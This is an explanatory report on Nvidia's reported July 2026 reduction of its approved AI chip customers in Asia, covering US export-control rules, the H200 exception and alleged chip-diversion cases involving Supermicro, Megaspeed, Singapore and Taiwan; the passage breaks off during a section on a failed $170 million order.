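# Nvidia's July 2026 cut to its list of approved AI chip customers in Asia

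## What does Nvidia sell in Asia, and which sales does US law restrict?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which much of the world's AI runs. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had removed more than half of its authorised customers in Asia. Those that remained were on an internal "white list" of customers that had passed Nvidia's checks and could still buy its AI chips. The reported purpose was to stop the chips reaching China, where US law has restricted their sale since 2022. Chinese companies have gained access to restricted chips despite the law, some illegally and some legally.

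Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H200, a powerful processor for training and running advanced AI models. In 2024, Nvidia launched Hopper's more capable successor, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and the later B300.

### From Nvidia to the end user

An H200 chip can pass through several companies before it is used in a data centre in Malaysia. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the chip in Taiwan. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds it into a finished server. The server maker sells the server, sometimes through a distributor, to a neocloud, a young cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The neocloud then rents the chip to an end user, meaning whoever finally uses the chip or its computing power. Nvidia's only direct customer in this chain is the server maker.

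Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report of February 2026, calls firms that buy from the company itself "direct customers". These include server makers, distributors, and some large cloud companies and AI developers. It lists neoclouds among the "indirect customers", who buy through the direct ones. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to 25 January 2026.

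It is hard to tell from Nvidia's accounts how much it sells in any one Asian country. The company assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. On that basis, US customers brought in $149.6 billion in the year to January 2026, Taiwanese customers $42.3 billion, customers in China and Hong Kong $19.7 billion, and customers everywhere else $4.3 billion, or 2% of the total. That last figure understates Southeast Asia's purchases of Nvidia chips. When a Malaysian neocloud buys its servers from Dell, the chips inside count as an American sale, and when it buys from a Taiwanese server maker, they count as Taiwanese.

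Nvidia has some information about what happens after the first sale. It estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers relates to end customers in the United States and Europe. But this regional estimate does not show who is using a particular server, and a buyer may have reasons to hide that.

This gap is central to the company's defence. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer or location to one that US rules forbid, and smuggling is deliberate, illegal diversion. Because Huang's statement is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if a customer that Nvidia trusted, or that customer's own customer,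 had diverted chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) summarises the defence as a claim that Nvidia did not know, and reports that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company.

### Which exports need a licence

An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a given place, buyer or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will receive it. The main measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a trader who ships a controlled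 chip from Malaysia on to China needs a licence for that second journey, called a re-export. For some destinations and buyers, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it good reason not to.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, when it required licences to export them to China. The rules depended mainly on the destination, so a seller could generally supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore without a licence.

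BIS closed that gap in rules that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rules required a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The embargoed countries make up Country Group D:5, a US list that had 22 countries at the time, including China. BIS also changed the technical thresholds and extended the presumption of denial to shipments to every country in the group.

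Neither set of rules required a general licence for a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent to buy chips for use in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have changed this. It required authorisation for exports to many more countries and gave each a quota. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its quota and refuse after that. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without these limits, but Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, decided not to enforce it. Licence requirements for Southeast Asia therefore stayed as they were in 2023 until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

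### The H200 exception

In April 2025 the administration tightened controls on sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In August the government granted licences for some H20 sales to China, which had brought in only about $60 million by the time of Nvidia's next annual report.

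President Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, when he announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to implement this on 13 January in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and the rule took effect two days later. BIS would judge applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case. The rule set a ceiling of 21,000 on TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth, and Blackwell's main data centre chips exceed that ceiling.

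The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.
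- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, so that no prohibited party can use the chips over a network.
- The applicant must list remote users located in China and seven other countries, or with an ultimate parent there.

Because the exception covers only exports from the United States, a chip made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan has to go to the United States for testing before it can go to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when the chip enters the United States.

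The exception also applies only within China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies elsewhere with a parent in China. A Chinese technology group might therefore have received a licence to install H200s in Beijing, while its subsidiary in Singapore would probably have been refused one for the same chip.

On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In mid-July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, said a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies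 to depend less on American technology and was restricting imports.

Beijing eased its import restrictions somewhat in August, when Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips under licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. The Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. In its forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI processors in China.

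Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in China that quarter, about 2% of its data centre revenue. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang's brief resignation, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. By then the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers. Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

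The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales. If those sales included all the chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far too little for a processor of this kind. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as revenue, or the estimate is too high. At the start of December 2026, Chinese companies had some H200s bought with the approval of both governments, and Nvidia had given no sign that more would follow.

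### Three routes to restricted computing power

With so few chips arriving through permitted sales, other routes mattered more. At the hearing of 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott grouped the three together as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, but the law has treated them quite differently from one another.

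| Route | October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling controlled chips into China | Illegal | Illegal |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China | Generally legal without a licence | Illegal without a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Renting chips in a data centre outside China | Generally legal | Generally legal, and still so in late 2025 |

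The simplest case is smuggling, in which someone buys servers in a country where the sale needs no licence, declares that they will stay there, and sends them to China. Nobody now disputes that this happens. Huang told the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). How many chips have been smuggled, and by whom, is much less certain.

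In the second route, the chips may never enter China. For example, a Chinese group sets up or buys a company in Singapore, and that company orders servers for a nearby data centre. Since November 2023, the seller has needed a licence for such a sale, however many holding companies there are between the buyer and its ultimate parent. The seller can't detect the problem from shipping documents, because the servers go where the documents say, so it has to find out who owns the customer. BIS addressed this duty again in guidance issued in May 2026.

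Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips without buying them. A neocloud without a Chinese parent buys the chips legally, keeps them in its own data centre, and sells computing time to a company in China. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. The controls apply to sending chips from one place or owner to another, and in this arrangement the chips stay with the neocloud. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that both companies train their leading models at least partly in Southeast Asian data centres. They could then run the finished models inside China on Chinese chips. Operators in Singapore said that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened the controls on the H20.

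Such leases were legal at the time, as long as a company outside China owned and managed the hardware. Tom's Hardware adds that the Diffusion Rule would have treated them as indirect violations of the export ban. The January 2026 screening conditions cover remote users only of chips exported to China under the H200 exception, so they placed no duty on a Malaysian neocloud that had not needed a licence to buy its servers.

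The second and third routes can look identical from outside, because in both, Nvidia servers run in a Malaysian data centre while engineers in China use them. The sale needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, but was lawful without one if the buyer has no Chinese parent and only rents the servers to a Chinese company. A neocloud can disguise the first kind of sale as the second by hiding its real owner, and a server maker that checks only the delivery address will not notice.

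## What was Nvidia reported to have done in July 2026, and how well is it established?

On Monday 13 July 2026 the Financial Times published a report by Zijing Wu on Nvidia's customers in Asia, citing three people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised it the same day, in a story that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried. According to that summary, the Financial Times made these claims:

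- Nvidia had introduced a white list of companies that had passed tougher compliance checks, and had more than halved the number of Asian customers authorised to buy its AI chips.
- Over the previous few months it had increased its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.
- More than half of its previous customers, neoclouds in particular, had failed the initial review and lost their authorisation.
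- Customers that failed could make changes and reapply.
- Nvidia's staff were visiting customers' data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users.
- Nvidia had tightened its procedures after pressure from Washington, and the Commerce Department was providing "oversight and political backing".

Neoclouds buy through server makers, so Nvidia presumably tells server makers which buyers they may supply, though Reuters did not describe the mechanism. A later Financial Times report indicates that Nvidia can do this. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers in November that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

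Failing the review also doesn't mean a company smuggled chips. Reuters mentioned no allegation against any company that failed, and Nvidia would have little reason to invite a known smuggler to reapply.

### How far other evidence supports the report

There is good evidence that Nvidia inspects some buyers and refuses to supply others, because its top lawyer has since testified about a site inspection and a list of blocked customers. The evidence is much weaker for the white list itself and the figure of more than half, which rest on the Financial Times' three sources.

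"People familiar with the matter" could be Nvidia employees, rejected customers or US officials, and the reliability of the figure depends on which they were. A neocloud that failed the review would know its own result and perhaps those of a few competitors. A source would need to have seen the overall results, or heard about them from someone who had, to know that more than half had failed. An outsider could more easily know about the methods, since a data centre operator would notice a visit from Nvidia's inspectors.

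Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report, which does not suggest that the report was wrong. Reuters contacted Nvidia and the Commerce Department outside business hours, and neither immediately replied. Nvidia had still not commented publicly on the white list when The Next Web published *Nvidia builds a white list* soon afterwards.

Many other outlets ran the story that week. They relied on the Financial Times, so their number adds nothing to the evidence.

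The most useful later evidence is the testimony that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave under oath to two House committees on 2 December. The committees released a 183-page transcript five days later. According to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters story, Teter said that in October 2025 he had called for a block on further chips for Megaspeed, after Nvidia could not satisfactorily inspect one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over possible chip diversion. Nvidia also blocked Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix.

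*What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) gives Teter's account of the inspection. Nvidia's team went to the site but heard that the Malaysian authorities were conducting their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. So Nvidia was sending staff to customers' data centres nine months before the Financial Times reported it, and a customer could lose its supply after an unsatisfactory visit. The episode does not show how many other customers Nvidia visited.

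Megaspeed went onto what AsiaOne calls an internal block list, which bars named companies from buying chips rather than limiting sales to named companies, as a white list would. Teter's testimony makes the white list more plausible, because Nvidia was already keeping track of which companies could buy, but it is not direct evidence that the white list exists. Reuters' summary of the testimony does not mention a white list.

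Teter also testified that Nvidia did not automatically tell all its server makers that it had blocked Megaspeed, so a server maker that did not know could have kept supplying Megaspeed. The white list would have the same weakness if Nvidia kept it internal, and it is not publicly known which server makers have seen it.

According to Teter, Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block either. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Commerce Department was overseeing Nvidia's checks by July 2026. Both could be true if Nvidia's relationship with the government had changed in the meantime, and the reported pressure from Washington would explain that.

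Even the date of the Megaspeed block is uncertain. The Commerce and Justice departments say that Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell list" in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected it. Evans reports that Teter could not recall a block in June and said he had ordered one in October. A federal investigation has left this four-month discrepancy about one well-known customer, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to reconstruct a review of all customers.

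Huang has spoken more generally about compliance. In May 2026, he put the responsibility on Nvidia's partners, saying "We insist our partners are compliant" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). By the Senate hearing on 3 December, he was saying that Nvidia itself was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman. That later statement is consistent with the Financial Times's July report, but equally consistent with many smaller changes.

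It is also unclear who at Nvidia would decide whether a customer had passed. On 1 December, in closed testimony to the House, Huang named Teter as the main person in charge of export controls. The next day, Teter said that no single executive had overall responsibility and that the sales, finance, legal and shipping departments shared it.

### What the report left open

The Next Web pointed out that the Financial Times did not say how many companies remained on the white list. Without that number, "more than half" could mean a cut from 12 customers to 5 or from 300 to 140.

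The number of customers removed is also a poor guide to how many chips they bought. Nvidia might have removed dozens of small neoclouds that together bought fewer servers than one large company that stayed on the list, or it might have removed a few of its biggest buyers in the region. These two cuts would affect diversion very differently.

It is also unclear where the removed customers were. Reuters wrote that Nvidia had cut the number of its authorised customers in Asia by more than half and increased its checks in three countries. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*, applied the figure to Asian customers in general. The Next Web did the same at first, but then wrote that the vetting had excluded more than half of the previous customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Webull's *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts More Than Half of Its Asian AI Chip Customers*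 refers to "parts of Asia".

These versions can differ widely. Suppose Nvidia had 200 customers in Asia, 80 of them in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and removed 45 of those 80. It would have cut more than half of its customers in the three countries but only 22.5% of those in Asia. If Nvidia carried out its review only in those countries, it could have cut more than half of its Asian customers only if more than half of them were there. No published figure shows whether they were.

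Reuters gave no reason for the choice of countries. The Next Web says the three had featured most often in recent diversion cases, but the only prosecution it describes, of a Supermicro co-founder, involves Taiwan and a Southeast Asian company. It gives no example from Japan. The November report of halted shipments listed Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but not Japan.

Reuters did not name any of the removed companies, so nobody can ask them what happened, and the story is hard to check. Reuters also did not say what happened to servers the companies had already ordered.

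The largest gap is that Nvidia had not published its criteria for passing, or for getting back on the list after failing. A neocloud with a Chinese ultimate parent and no export licence should have failed, because US law already barred the sale. Other companies might have failed because they had too many Chinese clients, could not document who their shareholders were, or had contracts that did not match what the inspectors found.

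A second Financial Times report, published on 3 November, gives a clue about Chinese clients. It said Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that the newspaper had five sources this time, who said Nvidia had given the instruction orally in recent months, without putting it in any official document. Nvidia's sales and regional teams monitored compliance. The requirement applied to cloud customers worldwide, but only to future contracts.

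If this is right, Nvidia did not object to a neocloud having Chinese clients as long as they accounted for less than half of its services. At least one of Nvidia's conditions would also have been made only verbally, so even published criteria might have been incomplete. However, neither Stan nor InternetUA connects the 51% requirement to the white list, and Nvidia may have applied the two separately.

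Nvidia responded to the November report by saying that data centres and cloud platforms running on American chips gave American developers the foundation they needed to compete globally. It added that US policy had long encouraged cloud services to use American infrastructure and attract customers worldwide. In the remarks InternetUA relayed, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the 51% requirement and did not mention the white list.

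### Errors in later accounts

Several retellings make the July report look better established or more detailed than it was. *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, an article for chip buyers by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, calls the story "Financial Times reporting confirmed by Reuters", but Reuters had written that it could not verify the story. The article also lists requirements for reinstatement without giving a source, so a company that had lost its authorisation would be unwise to rely on them.

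According to the same page, a loophole closed in July 2026, when Nvidia began to vet who owned its customers as well as where the chips were going. US law had made ownership relevant in November 2023, so if Nvidia began to check it properly only in 2026, it was late.

Webull, a brokerage, wrongly credits the story to Reuters "via the Financial Times". The Financial Times did the original reporting, and Reuters passed it on. A reader who saw both names might reasonably think two newsrooms had reported the story independently.

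Accounts also disagree about whether the white list was new. TaiwanPlus reports in *Nvidia Slashes Asia Buyer List in Bid To Stop AI Chips* that Nvidia cut an existing white list, while Wang describes the list as new. Reuters' wording allows either reading, reporting both that Nvidia introduced the list and that customers were "removed from the list". The simplest explanation is that Nvidia already had a set of authorised customers, reviewed them, and put those that passed on a new, shorter list. This fits Teter's testimony about a due-diligence process for new customers, which Megaspeed went through in 2023 without raising any red flags.

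The Tom's Hardware headline says that Nvidia "called customers" to check that their business was genuine, but the article, like Reuters, refers to interviews with end users. If Nvidia asked only the neoclouds, it would have only their own account of their business, which interviews with end users could contradict. The article also describes the companies that passed the checks as genuine businesses, not shell companies set up to forward chips to China. The criteria are unknown, so this doesn't mean that the companies that failed were shells.

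The Next Web concludes that Nvidia maintains the list at the government's request. Reuters' summary mentions pressure from Washington and the Commerce Department's oversight and backing, but does not say that officials asked for a white list, saw the names or approved them. If they did, a company that lost its authorisation was in effect subject to a government decision made without the published rules that govern an export licence.

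## How were restricted chips reaching China through other Asian countries?

Prosecutors in the United States and Asia have described several schemes to get Nvidia chips into China, and most follow the same plan. A company in another Asian country orders servers that it could lawfully receive, says it will use them itself, then sends them on to China. The chips travel inside finished servers, which makes individual processors much harder to trace, according to Tom's Hardware.

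These accounts come mainly from charges that no court has tested. In the largest case, one man has pleaded guilty and another is awaiting trial.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men connected with Supermicro, the Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

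The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls only Company-1. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme worked like this:

1. Brokers found customers in China, and Liaw and Chang told executives at Company-1 to order servers from Supermicro as if for Company-1's own use.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
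3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes.
5. The servers went to China, without the export licence that the journey required.

If Company-1 was in a country such as Malaysia and had no Chinese parent, only the last step needed a licence. Supermicro's shipping staff would have seen only what looked like an ordinary sale.

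The Justice Department says that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that "massive quantities" of them went to China. The only amount it specifically describes as diverted is at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often say the full $2.5 billion was diverted. The buyers may have been hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect for most exporters on 15 May, but the department's announcement gives no reason for the rush.

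Purchases on this scale attracted attention inside Supermicro. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, says the company's compliance team put holds on shipments to Company-1 and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, managing the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

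Prosecutors say the defendants also staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, for auditors to see in the warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025, after the real servers had allegedly left for China.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025, and the defendants allegedly reused some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then made false statements to the department's officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story. The Justice Department has described the footage in detail, but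 its March announcement does not explain what first led investigators to Company-1.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea is the strongest evidence that the scheme existed, because he was accused of helping to run it and has now admitted taking part. It does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang remains a fugitive. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to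 20 years in prison.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company too. Its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme.

A check of Company-1 before the sale could have caught the scheme, provided that Liaw and Chang were not involved in the check. If prosecutors are right that the leases were forged, Company-1 had nowhere to run the servers it was ordering. The compliance team seems to have asked where the servers would run, since there would otherwise have been little reason to forge leases. An inspector not chosen by Chang could have visited the data centres named in the leases, or called their owners, before any servers left Taiwan.

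### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia blocked in 2025, was a much more visible buyer than Company-1. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. It soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government had sanctioned for aiding China's military. By December 2026, its reported purchases had reached between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, for more than 136,000 processors (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*).

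US officials suspected that the company had a Chinese ultimate parent, which would have made unlicensed sales to it illegal from November 2023. They also suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Proving both would require ownership records and evidence of where the chips were.

Evidence for the second suspicion includes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the disclosed capacity of its data centres.

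A gap of this size is suspicious but does not prove smuggling. The missing chips might have been in storage or in data centres that Nvidia didn't visit, or Megaspeed might have sold them to a lawful buyer outside China. An inspection could settle the matter only if it covered every site and compared serial numbers with import records.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after what the Commerce and Justice departments describe as suspicious activity (News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026)). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told Congress that US authorities asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in late 2024 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*). They made a much broader request in May 2025. The US government says Nvidia blocked Megaspeed the next month, while Teter says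 it did so in October.

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025 and said a senior official had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department at its request. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) also records the Commerce Department's reply that it had acted "strictly by the book". In November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). Singapore has also been investigating the company.

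Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Server makers may have been filling older orders, or they may not have known about the block, since Nvidia had not automatically told all of them. The date of the block is also disputed, and imports between June and October 2025 would have violated a block that began in June but not one that began in October.

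#### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant in the Supermicro case and connected the case to Megaspeed for the first time. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to send Nvidia servers to China, including for Megaspeed and its customers. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling.

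The fullest account of the alleged method is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which the outlet produced with AI tools from the Justice Department's announcement and other news reports. Prosecutors say Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged the shipments to China, and used his companies to hide who was really buying. One of the customers was allegedly a Chinese conglomerate with ties to the military. The Justice Department says one of Shao's own businesses makes parts for China's missiles and radar.

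Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. According to the indictment, Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. On about 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". According to the government, Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed by July, when Liaw asked Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

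The episode is an example from Japan, one of the three countries where Nvidia had reportedly increased its checks. Inquisitr does not say whether the Japanese company received the servers or knew who they were for. It is also unclear how much these orders overlap with the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent.

Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has described itself as a "legitimate and lawful business" and said it is conducting an internal inquiry. Huang told senators in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, but promised to find out whether Megaspeed had done so. Shao, who faces three conspiracy charges, is a fugitive believed to be in China.

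Nvidia checked Megaspeed before selling to it. Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns (AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026)). It is hard to see why not, since a company with no revenue that wants billions of dollars' worth of hardware must be getting the money from someone, and Nvidia needed to know whether that was a Chinese parent. A stricter review could have prevented the sales.

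Supermicro, with two more years of information, reached the opposite conclusion about Megaspeed. The alleged response was to order servers in a Japanese company's name. Blocking Megaspeed by name could not have prevented that. A white list might have, because the Japanese company would have had to pass its own check. Even then, an inspector would have needed to ask why it wanted 1,000 servers and who was paying for them.

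### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia.

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). A preliminary investigation had found that the chips could bring the servers under US export restrictions. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination, and Singapore had asked the Malaysian and US governments to help find out.

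Because the charge is fraud, prosecutors have to show that the men deceived the suppliers, not that the servers reached China. They may be able to do this with documents and witnesses in Singapore. A conviction would therefore provide little evidence of where the chips ended up.

Singapore's authorities have also seized a $42 million mansion in their investigations of chip sales. The seizure suggests they think a lot of money was involved, but it is not a finding of guilt.

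A supplier might have exposed the alleged lie before the sale by asking the declared end user directly what it needed the servers for and visiting the data centre where it planned to install them. These checks would have been enough if the end user had no real use for the servers, but less effective if it was a working data centre company that intended to resell part of its order.

### Taiwan's raids and indictments

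Many of the smuggled servers start in Taiwan or pass through it. In May 2026, Taiwanese investigators carried out raids over suspected exports of Nvidia servers to China. That same month, Huang said Nvidia insisted on its partners being compliant.

Three months later, on 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted senior managers at Taiwanese firms and at the local branches of international companies. The managers had allegedly sold Supermicro servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026)). Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says the accused reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, and that they allegedly helped forge documents to hide the exports.

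Reports differ on how many people were indicted. Focus Taiwan's headline gives eight, while Ars Technica and Tom's Hardware (*Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*) give nine. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers contained the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The allegation about the Nvidia manager complicates Huang's defence, which rests on what Nvidia believed about its customers. If the manager knew that the papers were false, Nvidia would have to argue that this knowledge did not count as the company's. However, the indictment accuses individuals and does not show that anyone more senior knew.

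A customer check would have helped only if someone outside the scheme had done it. As in the American case, the accused reportedly include employees of the companies that should have been checking the buyers. An employee willing to forge export papers can also vouch for a false buyer. A second review by staff in another country, who contacted the buyer themselves, would have had a better chance of exposing the scheme.

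### A $170 million order that failed

In one American case, checks did stop the sale. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt by Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, to buy servers in California and send them to China through Thailand. Prosecutors say the defendants began planning in May 2023 and named Thai companies as the purported buyers.

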